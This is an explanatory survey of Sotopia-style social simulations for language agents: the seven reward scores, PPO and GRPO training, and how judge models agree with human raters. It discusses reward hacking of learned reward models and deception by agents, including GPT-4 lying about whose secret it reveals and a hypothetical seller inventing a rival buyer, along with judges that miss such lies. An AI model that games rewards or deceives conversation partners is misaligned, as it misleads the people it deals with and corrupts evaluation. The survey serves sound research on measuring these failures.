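# Multi-dimensional social rewards in Sotopia-style training of language agents

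## The simulated conversations and how agents are trained in them

Sotopia is a simulated environment in which two language models (programs that generate text, such as GPT-4) play characters with private goals and talk to each other. Another model then grades how each character did. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a test of social intelligence. The test puts a model into a social situation with someone who may want something else, whereas many earlier tests asked models questions about such situations.

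Since 2024, researchers have also used the grades to train models. A conversation with a good grade can serve as an example to imitate, or the grade can become a reward that the model is trained to increase. Each character receives seven grades, including ones for reaching their goal, keeping secrets and obeying social rules, and these can conflict. For example, a negotiator who closes a deal by revealing a secret scores well on the goal but badly on secrecy. Whoever designs the reward has to decide how much weight to give each grade.

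### What each character knows

An episode, meaning one complete simulated conversation, starts from a task: a scenario, two characters and a goal for each of them. The scenario is a short text that both characters can read. In one, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and another person is interested. The social goals are private. The buyer's goal is to get the chair for $80, the seller's is to sell it for $90, and neither can see the other's figure. (No price satisfies both, so somebody will be disappointed.)

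Each character has a profile with a name, age, gender, occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, and decision-making style. The profile also includes one fact that other people know about the character and one secret that the character wants nobody to know. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, and Zhou and colleagues corrected the few that were unrealistic or contradicted themselves. The secret may be unrelated to the character's goal in the conversation. In an example from *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy, and his secret is that he released classified government information online.

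In Sotopia, how much characters can read about each other depends on which of five relationships they have: family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers. Family members, friends and partners can read everything in each other's profile except the secret. Acquaintances can read the name, occupation, pronouns and public fact, and strangers can read nothing. The relationship also limits which characters can appear in a scenario, so a family dinner can only involve family members. Characters never see each other's goals, whatever their relationship, and have to infer them from the conversation.

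The characters act in turn. On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture or facial expression, take a physical action, do nothing, or leave. All actions are text, so when the model writes "smile and nod" or "call 911", the environment only adds the line to the record of the conversation. The episode ends when a character leaves or the conversation reaches 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it.

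### One blanket, two campers

The conference version of *SOTOPIA*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), describes an example episode in which two friends, Mia and William, are camping in the wilderness with only one blanket when the temperature drops. William's goal is to keep the blanket for himself, and Mia's is to convince him to share it. As friends, they know each other's personality and values, but neither knows the other's goal.

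Mia first asks William for the blanket. He replies that he is cold too and thinks he needs it more. She then asks if they could share it instead, which would make both of them warmer, but he says he is not comfortable being that close to her. Mia gives up and says she will wear more layers. Then, as a physical action, she puts on more clothes and moves away from him, and the episode ends.

In the evaluation, Mia did not achieve her goal, and the friendship seems to have suffered. William kept the blanket, which is all his goal required, so a reward based only on goal completion would treat his evening as a complete success. A reward that also counted the relationship would be lower, by an amount the designer chooses.

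Hidden goals also make strategy matter, and the models of 2023 were weak at it. In a phone sale from Zhou and colleagues, the asking price is $650, the seller hopes for $610 and the buyer hopes for $454. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at $454, so any further haggling took it over its target. A person in the same role first complained about the missing warranty and then bid $400. In that conversation, GPT-4 played the seller. It offered $620 and said this was slightly above its target price, which revealed roughly what its hidden target was.

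### The test sets

The original collection has 40 characters (20 men, 18 women and two nonbinary people, aged 21 to 63) and 90 scenarios. GPT-4 wrote sixty by reworking vignettes from existing datasets on everyday life, social norms and bargaining. The other thirty come from templates filled with data on classified advertisements and on strangers looking for a mutual friend. Zhou and colleagues checked the scenarios by hand and discarded a tenth of GPT-4's output. They drew five suitable pairs of characters for each scenario, for a total of 450 tasks. The training papers test on the same 90 scenarios, under the name Sotopia-all, but with fewer pairs. Yu and colleagues used two per scenario.

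Sotopia-hard consists of the 20 tasks in the collection with the largest estimated gap between the best score models could reach and the worst score GPT-4 might get. For each task, Zhou and colleagues estimated the best score as the models' average plus three standard deviations and GPT-4's worst score as its own average minus three standard deviations, keeping both within the range of the score. On the 20 selected tasks, people talking to other people averaged 6.15 out of 10 for goal completion, while GPT-4 talking to people averaged 4.85. The tasks were selected for being hard for the GPT-4 of June 2023, and later models may find different tasks hard.

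The training papers test on 14 hard scenarios. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the selection to the original paper, and Yu and colleagues use the same number. A task is probably a scenario with a particular pair of characters, which would explain how 20 tasks can fall within 14 scenarios. However, the scores would still come from different conversations, because Yu and colleagues ran ten pairs of characters through each scenario. A Sotopia-hard score from 2023 is therefore not directly comparable with one from a training paper.

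### Policy, partner and judge

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next utterance given the conversation so far. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Sam wants to convince Mia to join a trip, and Mia has just declined. The policy, playing Sam, receives the scenario, Sam's profile and goal, the part of Mia's profile that Sam may read, and the conversation so far. It returns a type of action and its content, such as saying "I totally understand!" or showing Mia photographs of the scenery. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible reply and sampling one, and training changes these probabilities.

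The partner is the model or person playing the other character, and the choice of partner affects the goal score a good deal. In one of the 2023 episodes, GPT-4 tried to find out whether the two characters had a friend in common. Its partner, Meta's Llama 2, kept failing to answer, and both failed the task. Yu and colleagues measured the effect by running one trained policy with five partners. Its average goal score on Sotopia-hard ranged from 6.38 with DeepSeek-V3 to 7.75 with a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o.

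The judge is the language model that reads the finished episode and assigns the scores. Zhou et al. and Wang et al. used GPT-4, and Yu et al. used GPT-4o. For each of the seven scores, the judge must write out its reasoning before giving a whole number. Its scores track human ratings far better on goal completion than on secrets.

### Learning by copying

Behaviour cloning is supervised training on conversations that a stronger model has produced. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new tasks and then play both characters in them. Each round of training used 100 tasks, with ten conversations per task. They then trained Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, to produce the action GPT-4 had taken at each turn, given the same context. The test uses the same 40 characters but none of the training tasks.

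Copying is stable and takes little compute. Yu and colleagues needed about an hour on a single graphics processor for this step. But copying doesn't distinguish the teacher's lines that worked from those that didn't, so unless someone filters the data first, the agent learns from GPT-4's clumsy opening bids as much as from its shrewd ones.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own utterances, making replies that score well more probable and replies that score badly less probable. Scoring is difficult in a Sotopia conversation because the judge grades a whole episode, while the policy has to learn about single utterances. Dividing a conversation's result among its utterances is called credit assignment. The judge is also slow and expensive to run on the huge number of replies the policy generates during training.

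A reward model reduces the expense by learning to predict the judge's scores and then supplying the reward while the policy learns. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o label each utterance after reading the whole conversation. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict those labels by minimising the squared error. This model sees only the utterance and the conversation before it, so it has to predict GPT-4o's labels without knowing how the conversation turned out. If it scores some kinds of utterance too highly, the policy can learn to produce them. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

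The raw reward is still a poor guide to what the policy should change. Suppose a reply earns 7 out of 10. If most replies at that point of the conversation would have earned 4, the policy should give such replies more often. If most would have earned 9, it should give them less often. The quantity that matters is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation, which in Sotopia means the conversation so far and the character's own goal, and a is the utterance. Q is the expected reward after saying a in s, and V is the expected reward from the policy's usual behaviour in s. Training makes an utterance more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

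PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, estimates V with an extra model, often called the critic. It also limits how far the policy can move in one step. Let ρ be the probability of an utterance under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. With that value, an utterance with a positive advantage stops earning anything extra once it has become 1.2 times as probable as before. The limit is there because the advantages are only estimates, and a policy that leaps after a wrong estimate can lose abilities that it already had.

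GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of alternative replies to the same situation, the reward model scores each of them, and the average of the group takes the place of V:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four replies earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update that follows is limited in size, as in PPO.

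Yu and colleagues apply GRPO one turn at a time, with 16 replies per situation. They cut each conversation into separate situations, and the reward model scores each new reply without waiting for the partner's answer. This makes training much simpler, but the policy can learn about the later consequences of a remark only through the reward model. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the 16 replies from the reward of each one, so if all of them reveal a secret to the same degree, a penalty for leaking cancels out of the advantages. The penalty can steer the policy only when some replies leak more than others.

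It is unclear how much agents trained this way have really improved, for two reasons. First, agents trained on a composite reward, which combines several of the seven scores, may still reach their goals by leaking secrets and breaking social rules. Whether the reward prevents this may depend on which scores it includes, and Yu and colleagues combine goal completion, relationship and knowledge but leave out secrets and social rules. Second, the judge may be unreliable, because models of the same family often supply the training signal and then grade the result.

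## What the seven scores measure

The seven scales each have eleven steps but start at different values. Zhou and colleagues chose meaningful ranges, so a negative relationship score means the relationship got worse. The table paraphrases the questions they asked GPT-4.

| Score | Range | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | What the character's goals were, and how far the character achieved them |
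| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the character behaved naturally and in line with their personality and values |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | What the character learned, and whether it was new and important to them |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | What secret or "secretive intention" the character wanted to keep, and whether they kept it |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | How the relationship changed, and whether the character's status or reputation changed too |
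| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character violated any moral rules or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, from money and food to jobs and stock |

Human raters answered the same questions about a sample of episodes. Their instructions also included commented examples of good and bad ratings, which the printed GPT-4 prompt lacks. These examples are often the best guide to what a particular score means.

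### Where the scores come from

For goal completion, Zhou and colleagues cite the sociologist Max Weber and treat goals as the main drivers of behaviour. Raters should give some credit for effort or partial success, so an agent that fails to reach its goal can still score above 0. The top of the scale is less clearly defined. In a sale, for example, the buyer's goal includes a bonus for paying less than the target price and a penalty for paying significantly more. The raters' instructions treat the target as the standard goal and the lowest possible price as a stretch goal, so a buyer who pays exactly the target has succeeded but could have done better.

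The idea of believability comes from work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) on simulated characters that plausibly imitate people. The judge checks whether the character mixes up their identity, repeats other people's words for no reason or is too polite for the situation. It then compares the character's behaviour with their profile.

The relationship and knowledge scores both draw on Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory of human motivation. For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues also cite the psychologist Steven Reiss's theory of 16 basic human desires and describe curiosity as a fundamental trait. For relationships, they also cite work on prosocial behaviour by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. The examples given to raters discourage generous scores on both. Learning a used car's mileage and condition before buying it is useful but doesn't merit a 10 for knowledge. A 5 for relationship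 means something like two strangers becoming best friends, while merely reaching an agreement earns 0 or 1.

The financial score comes from game theory. Raters should consider both what a gain is worth in the real world and how much it matters to the character, so a free pizza earns 1 point. Health doesn't count, so if a character ends up with an ambulance bill and medical care, only the bill belongs in this score.

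Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for secrecy when they explain the secret score. The first is that leaking secrets often leaves a player worse off. They support this by again citing one of their game theory sources, a 2006 paper by Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm about a poker-playing program. The second is the human need to keep some things private, for which they cite Reiss. Both reasons matter for the hard cases below.

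Social rules is the only score for which Zhou and colleagues cite no source. They divide the rules into legal rules, which institutions enforce with punishment, and social norms, such as not speaking loudly in a library. In the raters' examples, a −10 means a felony. One rater gave Oliver −8 for taking more than his fair share when dividing up some possessions, and the instructions describe this as a misunderstanding of the scale.

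### Why secrets and rules can only cost points

The two norm scores have a maximum of 0 because Zhou and colleagues consider keeping secrets and following rules a baseline that earns no credit. A positive range would also let an agent collect points in training by making a show of obeying the law while doing nothing about its goal.

A 0 for secrecy or social rules is hard to interpret because it is also the default score. Suppose one character's partner spends fifteen turns trying to get a secret out of them and fails, while another character's partner only wants to talk about dinner. Both characters get 0 for secrecy, although only the first has shown any ability to keep a secret. Likewise, a character who talks a friend out of shoplifting gets the same social-rules score as one who was never in that situation. A model can therefore average close to 0 because it behaves well under pressure,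 because it rarely comes under pressure in the scenarios, or because the judge misses violations.

A character who stays silent or leaves on the first turn gets a perfect result on both norm scores, so only the other five scores give the agent a reason to stay and talk.

### Donovan gets his comedy

In the Sotopia-π paper, Wang, Yu and colleagues give their human raters a complete example, which Yu and colleagues reprint. In the example conversation, Donovan tries to get Noah to watch a comedy. He adapts his argument to Noah's replies and offers to buy him a boba tea, and they agree on the comedy.

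Donovan gets 9 for believability because he talks naturally and responds to what Noah says. He gets 3 for relationship because the friends settled their difference respectfully and the offer of tea strengthened the friendship. His knowledge score is 2, with the comment that he learned nothing new. He gets 0 for secrecy, since he never hinted at his leak, and 0 for social rules, since he respected Noah's preferences and broke no moral rule or law. His financial score is −1 because the tea is a small material loss. He gets 9 for goal completion because he gave Noah good reasons and Noah agreed. The plain average, which Sotopia calls the overall score, is 22/7, or about 3.1.

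Some of these scores don't seem to follow the rules. If Donovan learned nothing, the instructions from Zhou and colleagues call for a 0 for knowledge, so the 2 is unexplained. The 3 for relationship also looks high for two good friends choosing a film, since an agreement alone should earn 0 or 1. Differences of a point or two are unsurprising on an eleven-step scale, but raters were supposed to learn the scale from this example.

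The −1 is more instructive because it shows the harm that came with Donovan's success in a separate score from the success itself. This separation is the main advantage of having seven scores.

The social-rules score of 0 also shows that the judge rates conduct during the conversation. Donovan's leak of classified information was presumably a crime, but he committed it before the episode began.

### Cases the definitions leave open

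Zhou and colleagues recognise that a character can win trust by revealing a secret, and cite research by Mariela Jaffé and Maria Douneva (2020) on how sharing secrets affects closeness. However, their question to the judge makes no exception for secrets revealed for this reason. In one of their episodes, two prison inmates talk shortly before one of them is due to be executed. Sasha, whose goal is to persuade Lily to confess, opens by admitting that she once covered up something her brother had done. Lily calls the admission brave but still refuses to confess.

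Zhou and colleagues present this as a model giving away its secret too easily. It is also a familiar tactic, since people often confide in someone when they want to hear a confidence in return. Under the original definition, Sasha should lose points for secrecy whether or not the tactic works. Any benefit has to appear in another score, such as relationship. In one of the raters' examples for that score, Eli reveals a secret affair, and the instructions cite with approval a rater who counts his honesty as good for the relationship.

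Two later papers describe the secret score differently. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), on a system for running large social simulations, defines it as keeping information private while building trust through "selective disclosure". *ALSO* (2026), on optimising the strategies of social agents, refers to "appropriate handling" of private information and lowers the score only for inappropriate disclosure. Under either definition, Eli might lose no points. The original definition is at least easier to check, because the judge only has to decide whether a character revealed the secret, not whether doing so was appropriate.

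A second difficulty is that the score covers both the secret in the character's profile, such as the one Donovan leaked, and a "secretive intention", such as a hidden bargaining limit. The seller in the phone sale protected the profile secret but disclosed something that mattered to the deal by all but naming the target price. The poker paper's reason for secrecy applies to this second kind of leak, while Reiss's desire for privacy fits the profile secret better.

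Both kinds share a single scale, and it's unclear how they compare. It's also unclear whether a price limit is a "critical" secret in a conversation that is entirely about price. Even an ordinary request could lose points if a judge read the wording literally. Donovan could hardly persuade Noah to watch a comedy without revealing that he wanted to watch one. The rater rightly took no points off for this, but another judge could count it as a revealed intention.

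Definitions of the social-rules score differ on whether rude but legal behaviour counts as a violation. The definition in the main text of Zhou and colleagues includes norms of politeness, and their raters should treat impoliteness as a minor violation. In one approved example, a rater takes points off Ethan because he kept negotiating after Ava had offered him the pizza and dessert. But the question to GPT-4 mentions only "moral rules or laws", and a judge could easily decide that pressing a friend for more pizza breaks neither. Among later papers, *SOTOPIA-S4* gives politeness as an example of a social norm, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-Ω*, refer to "ethical or legal boundaries", which would leave out most rudeness.

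Behaviour can score high on believability and low on the norm scores when a character's profile makes bad behaviour plausible. If Donovan had offered to show Noah a classified file in return for choosing the comedy, the offer would have been entirely in character for a man with his history. His believability score might have stayed at 9 while his secret and social-rules scores fell sharply. A character whose profile emphasises respect for authority would lose believability for the same offer, so how much breaking a rule lowers the total score depends partly on who breaks it.

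That effect is probably small. Wang, Yu and colleagues tell raters not to rely heavily on logical soundness, especially regarding social norms, and to take off at most 4 points for a logical inconsistency. In their example, a 50-year-old school principal tries to keep a tired friend up late, and they consider one rater's believability score of 3 too low. People, including school principals, do behave inconsiderately, and the believability score is a poor way to discourage it.

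### A lie has no score of its own

None of the seven scores measures honesty. Yu and colleagues mention in passing that a misleading claim can get an agent a better result in a negotiation, and use this to argue that the quality of a single remark is only loosely related to the final outcome.

Suppose the phone seller, who hopes for $610, invents a rival buyer who has offered $640, and the real buyer pays $630. The seller's goal score rises because the price beat the target, and the financial score rises too. The secret score stays at 0 because the lie kept the real limit hidden. Believability is unlikely to drop, since real sellers tell lies like this. Even the buyer may gain a point or two for knowledge, because a rival offer is new and important information and the judge isn't asked whether it is true.

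The relationship score may fall if the buyer discovers the lie, which is unlikely within 20 turns, or if the judge lowers it anyway because it can see what the buyer cannot. The social-rules score depends on whether the judge thinks inventing another buyer violates a moral rule. Many people would say that it does, and many would call it ordinary haggling. A lie therefore loses points only if the judge decides that it broke a rule, damaged the relationship or made the seller's conduct unbelievable.

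The judge also cannot check some lies. It has access to both characters' goals and profiles, so it can detect when a seller misstates a price limit, but the simulated world contains few other facts. In one of the episodes of Zhou and colleagues, a human buyer haggling over the phone says that a shop would charge about the same. Sotopia contains no shop or market price, so the judge has no way to establish whether the remark is true.

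The definitions don't require anyone to lie. The seller could have refused to discuss other offers and kept a perfect score on secrets. But the lie may earn a higher reward than the refusal, and none of the seven questions reliably removes that advantage.

Some tasks almost require lying. Wang, Yu and colleagues examined a Sotopia task in which each character must reveal one of their own secrets without letting the other know whose it is, using ten combinations of characters and relationships. GPT-3.5 almost always revealed the secret as its character's own, often in the exact words of the profile, and the model trained to imitate GPT-4 mostly avoided the subject. GPT-4 did much better by attributing the secret to "a friend of mine" or to a story that the character had heard. This strategy is skilful, as Wang, Yu and colleagues say, but it works by lying.

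Researchers outside Sotopia have measured honesty separately. *AI-LieDar* (2024) describes 60 scenarios in which being useful conflicts with being truthful, and uses a dedicated evaluator to grade degrees of truthfulness. Over 2,160 simulated conversations, removing the motive to lie raised the rate of truthful behaviour by about 40%, while the rate of outright falsification changed less. Much of the untruthfulness was probably evasion or half-truth, which a simple count of false statements would miss. Truthfulness also affected success more when the goal was easy to quantify, as in selling something, and Sotopia's sales scenarios have goals of this kind.

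*Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents bidding for contracts, uses an auditing model to measure deception in three ways. The deception rate is the share of sessions with at least one falsehood. Intensity is the average number of distinct deceptive claims per session, and density is the share of turns that contain deception. If an agent made three false claims across two of its ten turns, the session would count towards the rate, add 3 to the intensity total and have a density of 0.2. Sotopia's judge could report the same figures beside its seven scores, so that readers could see whether a model that closes more deals also lies more often, without guessing the reason for a social-rules score of −1.

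The closest work to this in the Sotopia literature is *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which keeps the original seven scores and reports binary outcomes as its main results. It also adds three experimental ratings of how an agent handles information, and the judge must link each rating to particular turns. One rates whether the agent distinguishes stated facts from its own assumptions and corrects its mistakes. This partly fixes the weakness in the knowledge score, since an agent that accepts a guess as fact should now score lower. However, this rating measures how well an agent understands its partner, and an agent can understand its partner well while deceiving them.

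### How later papers change the scores

Later papers do not always use, or at least print, the same seven scales. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the financial score a range of 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5, as do Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*. The list in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) matches theirs almost word for word. All three papers give the overall score a range of −25/7 to 45/7 (about −3.6 to 6.4). With the original financial scale, the range is −30/7 to 40/7 (about −4.3 to 5.7).

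The different range given for the financial score may be an error that spread from paper to paper. Wang, Li and colleagues refer readers to the original paper for the judge's prompts, which ask for a number between −5 and 5. If their judge used those prompts, the financial scores remain comparable and only the stated ranges are wrong. If the scale did change, the judge can no longer record a loss, such as the cost of Donovan's tea.

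The range matters most when a method rescales the scores before combining them. *ALSO* converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 based on where it falls in its range. It keeps the original range of −5 to 5 for the financial score, so a financial score of 1 becomes 0.6. With a range of 0 to 10, the same score would become 0.1.

Yu and colleagues had to rework three of the definitions to score single utterances. They found the original definition of goal completion ambiguous and added guidelines for it. The most relevant utterance should get the highest score, and once a character has reached the goal, later utterances should get no more than 1. An utterance also counts as effective if the partner responds positively to it. That is a sensible test of persuasion, but the lie about a rival buyer would pass it easily, because the buyer responds by raising the offer.

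*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) makes the most drastic change, keeping only two of the seven scores, believability and goal completion. It puts the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row, with a memory of earlier episodes. Believability measures whether a character stays consistent as the history grows, and goal completion measures whether the character can use what it has learned about the other. For instance, a character who has already given to one charity may be harder to persuade the next time.

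Goel and Zhu found that GPT-4 gave believability scores that were too high, especially late in a chain, when the record had become very long. They therefore added a checklist of eight faults, among them repeating sentences, ignoring the other character's questions and carrying on talking after both goals are settled. Each fault costs 5 points:

believability = max(initial score − 5 × number of faults, 0)

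An initial believability score of 9 drops to 4 after one fault and to 0 after two. This is much harsher than the guidance of Wang, Yu and colleagues, under which a single repetition should not reduce the score to 1. The checklist also moves some behaviors from one score to another. For example, it lowers believability when a character repeats its private goal word for word, whereas the original question about secretive intentions would place this under secrecy.

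Long chains of episodes would be a good way to study the harm that lies do. A buyer who doesn't discover in one conversation that the rival is invented might well discover it over 40, and the relationship score could then reflect the damage. Goel and Zhu's evaluation does not include that score.

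## How well judging models agree with people

The definitions of the seven scores leave much to interpretation, so a judging model is useful only if it interprets them roughly as people do. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having GPT-4 and human raters score the same episodes. The agents in those episodes had not been trained on GPT-4's scores, which makes this an easier test than judging agents that had. Wang, Yu and colleagues later found that the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew after they trained agents on GPT-4's ratings.

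### The 2023 validation

Zhou and colleagues report a sample of 200 episodes in their main text but 222 in their appendix, of which 180 had models in both roles and 42 had a person in at least one. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of 235 workers, 43 qualified. The researchers turned away workers whose ratings on a trial episode correlated poorly with their own, and two of the researchers read the workers' written reasons to check that they followed the guidelines. Two workers then rated each episode. Like GPT-4, they could see both characters' goals and backgrounds.

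This procedure might have excluded a worker who thought that pressing a friend for more pizza was perfectly polite. Agreement with these raters therefore shows that GPT-4 applies the scales as the researchers intended, which is a narrower finding than agreement with the public about what counts as rude.

To measure how well the raters agreed with each other, Zhou and colleagues grouped each eleven-step scale into five bins and calculated Randolph's kappa:

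κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Randolph's version sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of bins, here 0.2. Kappa was 0.503, so two raters chose the same bin about 60% of the time. The 0.503 is the plain average of seven very different kappas. The table shows all seven beside the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the average human rating. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation.

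| Score | Agreement between raters (κ) | GPT-4 and people, model playing the character | GPT-4 and people, person playing the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
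| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | none given |

GPT-4's ratings agree most clearly with people's on goal completion, and Wang, Yu and colleagues cite this result as their reason for training on that score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can stand in for human raters on some scores when models play the characters, but only on goal completion when people do. They write that the correlations were lower for human players on every other score, although their figure for social rules rose from 0.33 to 0.42. With only 42 episodes involving people, differences of that size may be noise. The fall on the financial score is harder to attribute to noise. One possible reason for it is that people wrote much less than GPT-4 (16.8 words per turn on Sotopia-hard, against 45.5), so the judge would have had to infer more.

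GPT-4 agreed with the human raters least on the secret score, even though the raters agreed with each other more on that score than on any other.

### How a judge can be right 94 times in 100 and correlate at 0.22

Suppose a judge and a group of people rate 100 characters for secrecy. The people give −5 to the four characters they find leaked something, and 0 to the rest. The judge also gives −5 to four characters and 0 to the rest, but only one of its four is among the people's four. The judge and the people then agree on 94 of the 100 characters, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.22, the same as GPT-4's.

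Now suppose that half of the characters leak and the judge makes the same six mistakes, missing three leaks and reporting three that didn't happen. The correlation is 0.88, because the scores now vary enough for the judge's correct ratings to raise it.

A low correlation on a score that is almost always 0 therefore doesn't show that the judge is usually wrong, but it still matters if the goal is to detect leaked secrets. In the first example, the judge missed three of the four real leaks, and three of the four leaks it reported were false. A judge that gave everybody 0 would have done better, with 96 correct ratings. Its correlation would be undefined, though, because the formula divides by the variation in each set of scores and its scores wouldn't vary. This is probably why Zhou and colleagues give no correlation for secrets when people played the characters. It would also explain why Llama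 2, which they tried as a judge, has undefined correlations on both norm scores. Its correlation on goal completion was only 0.24.

Kappa has a related problem. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), on persuasion in spoken conversations with AI, a human coder marked the persuasion technique "questions" as present in all 19 cases, and the model judge marked it in 17. They agreed 89.5% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa was 0. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, so when one rater always says yes, it attributes all the agreement to chance. Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one half when there are two categories, gives 0.79 for the same data.

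Zhou and colleagues used Randolph's version of kappa, so the 0.95 for secrets mostly reflects both raters giving nearly everybody a 0. The same effect raises the figure for social rules. Without the two norm scores, the average kappa drops from 0.503 to about 0.37.

### Where GPT-4 rated above people

A high correlation can also mislead, because constant errors don't affect it. If people give three characters 3, 5 and 7 for goal completion and the judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 although every score is two points too high. A constant error is harmless for ranking agents, but it matters when the score itself has a meaning, as with the norm scores, where 0 means that nothing went wrong.

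More than 74% of GPT-4's scores fell within a standard deviation of the human scores. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it gave higher scores more often than lower ones. Zhou and colleagues also compared its average scores with the lowest and highest scores that people gave the same character. On five dimensions, GPT-4's averages were usually inside the human range or close to it, even for believability and knowledge, where the correlations are poor. On secrets and social rules, its averages were often far above the human range, and Zhou and colleagues call GPT-4 "overly optimistic" on both.

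For breaking social rules, human raters deducted an average of 0.36 points from characters played by GPT-4, 0.59 from those played by GPT-3.5 and 0.67 from those played by Llama 2. GPT-4 as judge deducted 0.07, 0.08 and 0.11. People deducted five to seven times as much, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of averages don't cover exactly the same conversations. The human scores also show a difference between the models that is almost absent from GPT-4's scores.

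On the other scores, the size of GPT-4's overestimate varied with the model being judged. Its average goal completion score was 0.3 above the human average for characters played by GPT-4, but 1.3 above it for GPT-3.5 and 1.1 above it for Llama 2. For Llama 2's believability, GPT-4 gave 8.10 and people gave 4.28. Overrating weak agents more than strong ones makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

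On Sotopia-hard, GPT-4 and people rated the same 60 conversations, 20 between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. GPT-4's average for secrets was 0 in every group, so it didn't take a single point off anyone. Human raters took an average of half a point off people who were talking to other people. The difference for social rules is similar:

| Who played the character | Judge: GPT-4 | Judges: people |
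|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, talking to a person | 0 | −0.38 |
| A person, talking to GPT-4 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| A person, talking to a person | −0.10 | −0.45 |

These figures are clearer evidence of GPT-4's leniency about norms than of a preference for its own conversations. GPT-4 excused its own rule-breaking and punished its partner's, which looks like favouritism in the first two rows, but it was nearly as lenient towards people who were talking to each other (third row). It also scored its own goal completion on these tasks lower than people did, at 4.85 against 5.25.

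Judging models are nevertheless known to favour their own output. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite research on this bias and on a related bias towards familiar text, and use judges from three companies to limit the effect. Zhou and colleagues mention factual inconsistency and positional bias, in which the order of the material affects the verdict.

More detailed instructions didn't fix the norm scores. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of each part of each scale, such as what a relationship score between −5 and −3 means, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.03 for secrets and from 0.33 to −0.59 for social rules. If correct, the last figure means that GPT-4 tended to give lower scores to characters whom people scored higher. That is strange enough to suggest a misprint, especially since Zhou and colleagues describe the overall result as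 only slightly worse.

### Labels on single utterances

Credit assignment is harder to check than a concrete outcome, such as whether a buyer got a chair for $80. Yu and colleagues had four people label every utterance in 20 dialogues to check GPT-4o's labels.

GPT-4o's correlations with the four annotators were 0.64, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.77, an average of 0.71. The annotators' correlations with each other ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 and averaged 0.82, so GPT-4o came fairly close to agreeing with the annotators as well as they agreed with each other. Three of the annotators agreed with every other annotator more than with GPT-4o. The fourth agreed with GPT-4o slightly more than with one other annotator, whose labels were the least typical of the group.

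This check is more informative than the 2023 validation in one respect, because it uses the same measure for agreement among people and for agreement between people and the judging model. Zhou and colleagues reported kappa for people and correlation for GPT-4, so we can't tell from their figures how close GPT-4 came to an ordinary human rater.

The check is also small. Utterances in the same dialogue depend on each other, so 20 dialogues contain less independent evidence than the number of utterances suggests. Yu and colleagues had refined the prompt on earlier human annotations, so a model without such a prompt might do worse. They don't state which of the seven scores the labels were for. The check doesn't show that GPT-4o can identify the utterance that leaked a secret.

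The judge's score for the whole episode can add further error, because the reward for an utterance is its label multiplied by that score. If the judge overrates the episode by 20%, the reward for every utterance in it is 20% too high, even if the labels are accurate.

### Judges that agree with one another

Yu and colleagues also had several language models label the same utterances. Correlations between their labels were above 0.7, even when weaker models replaced GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that a good prompt matters more than a powerful judge.

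The result rules out some problems, such as GPT-4o having a quirk of giving high labels to remarks that mention the weather, which the other models probably wouldn't share. But models learn from overlapping text, often learn from each other's output, and here followed the same prompt, so they can easily make the same mistake. If they all excuse the phone seller's lie about a rival buyer, they agree perfectly with each other but not with a human rater who objects to it.

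*Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, states that "Agreement between judges is not accuracy". It compares three recent models as judges, using the same rubric on 600 responses, and the two strongest reached a kappa of 0.80 with each other.

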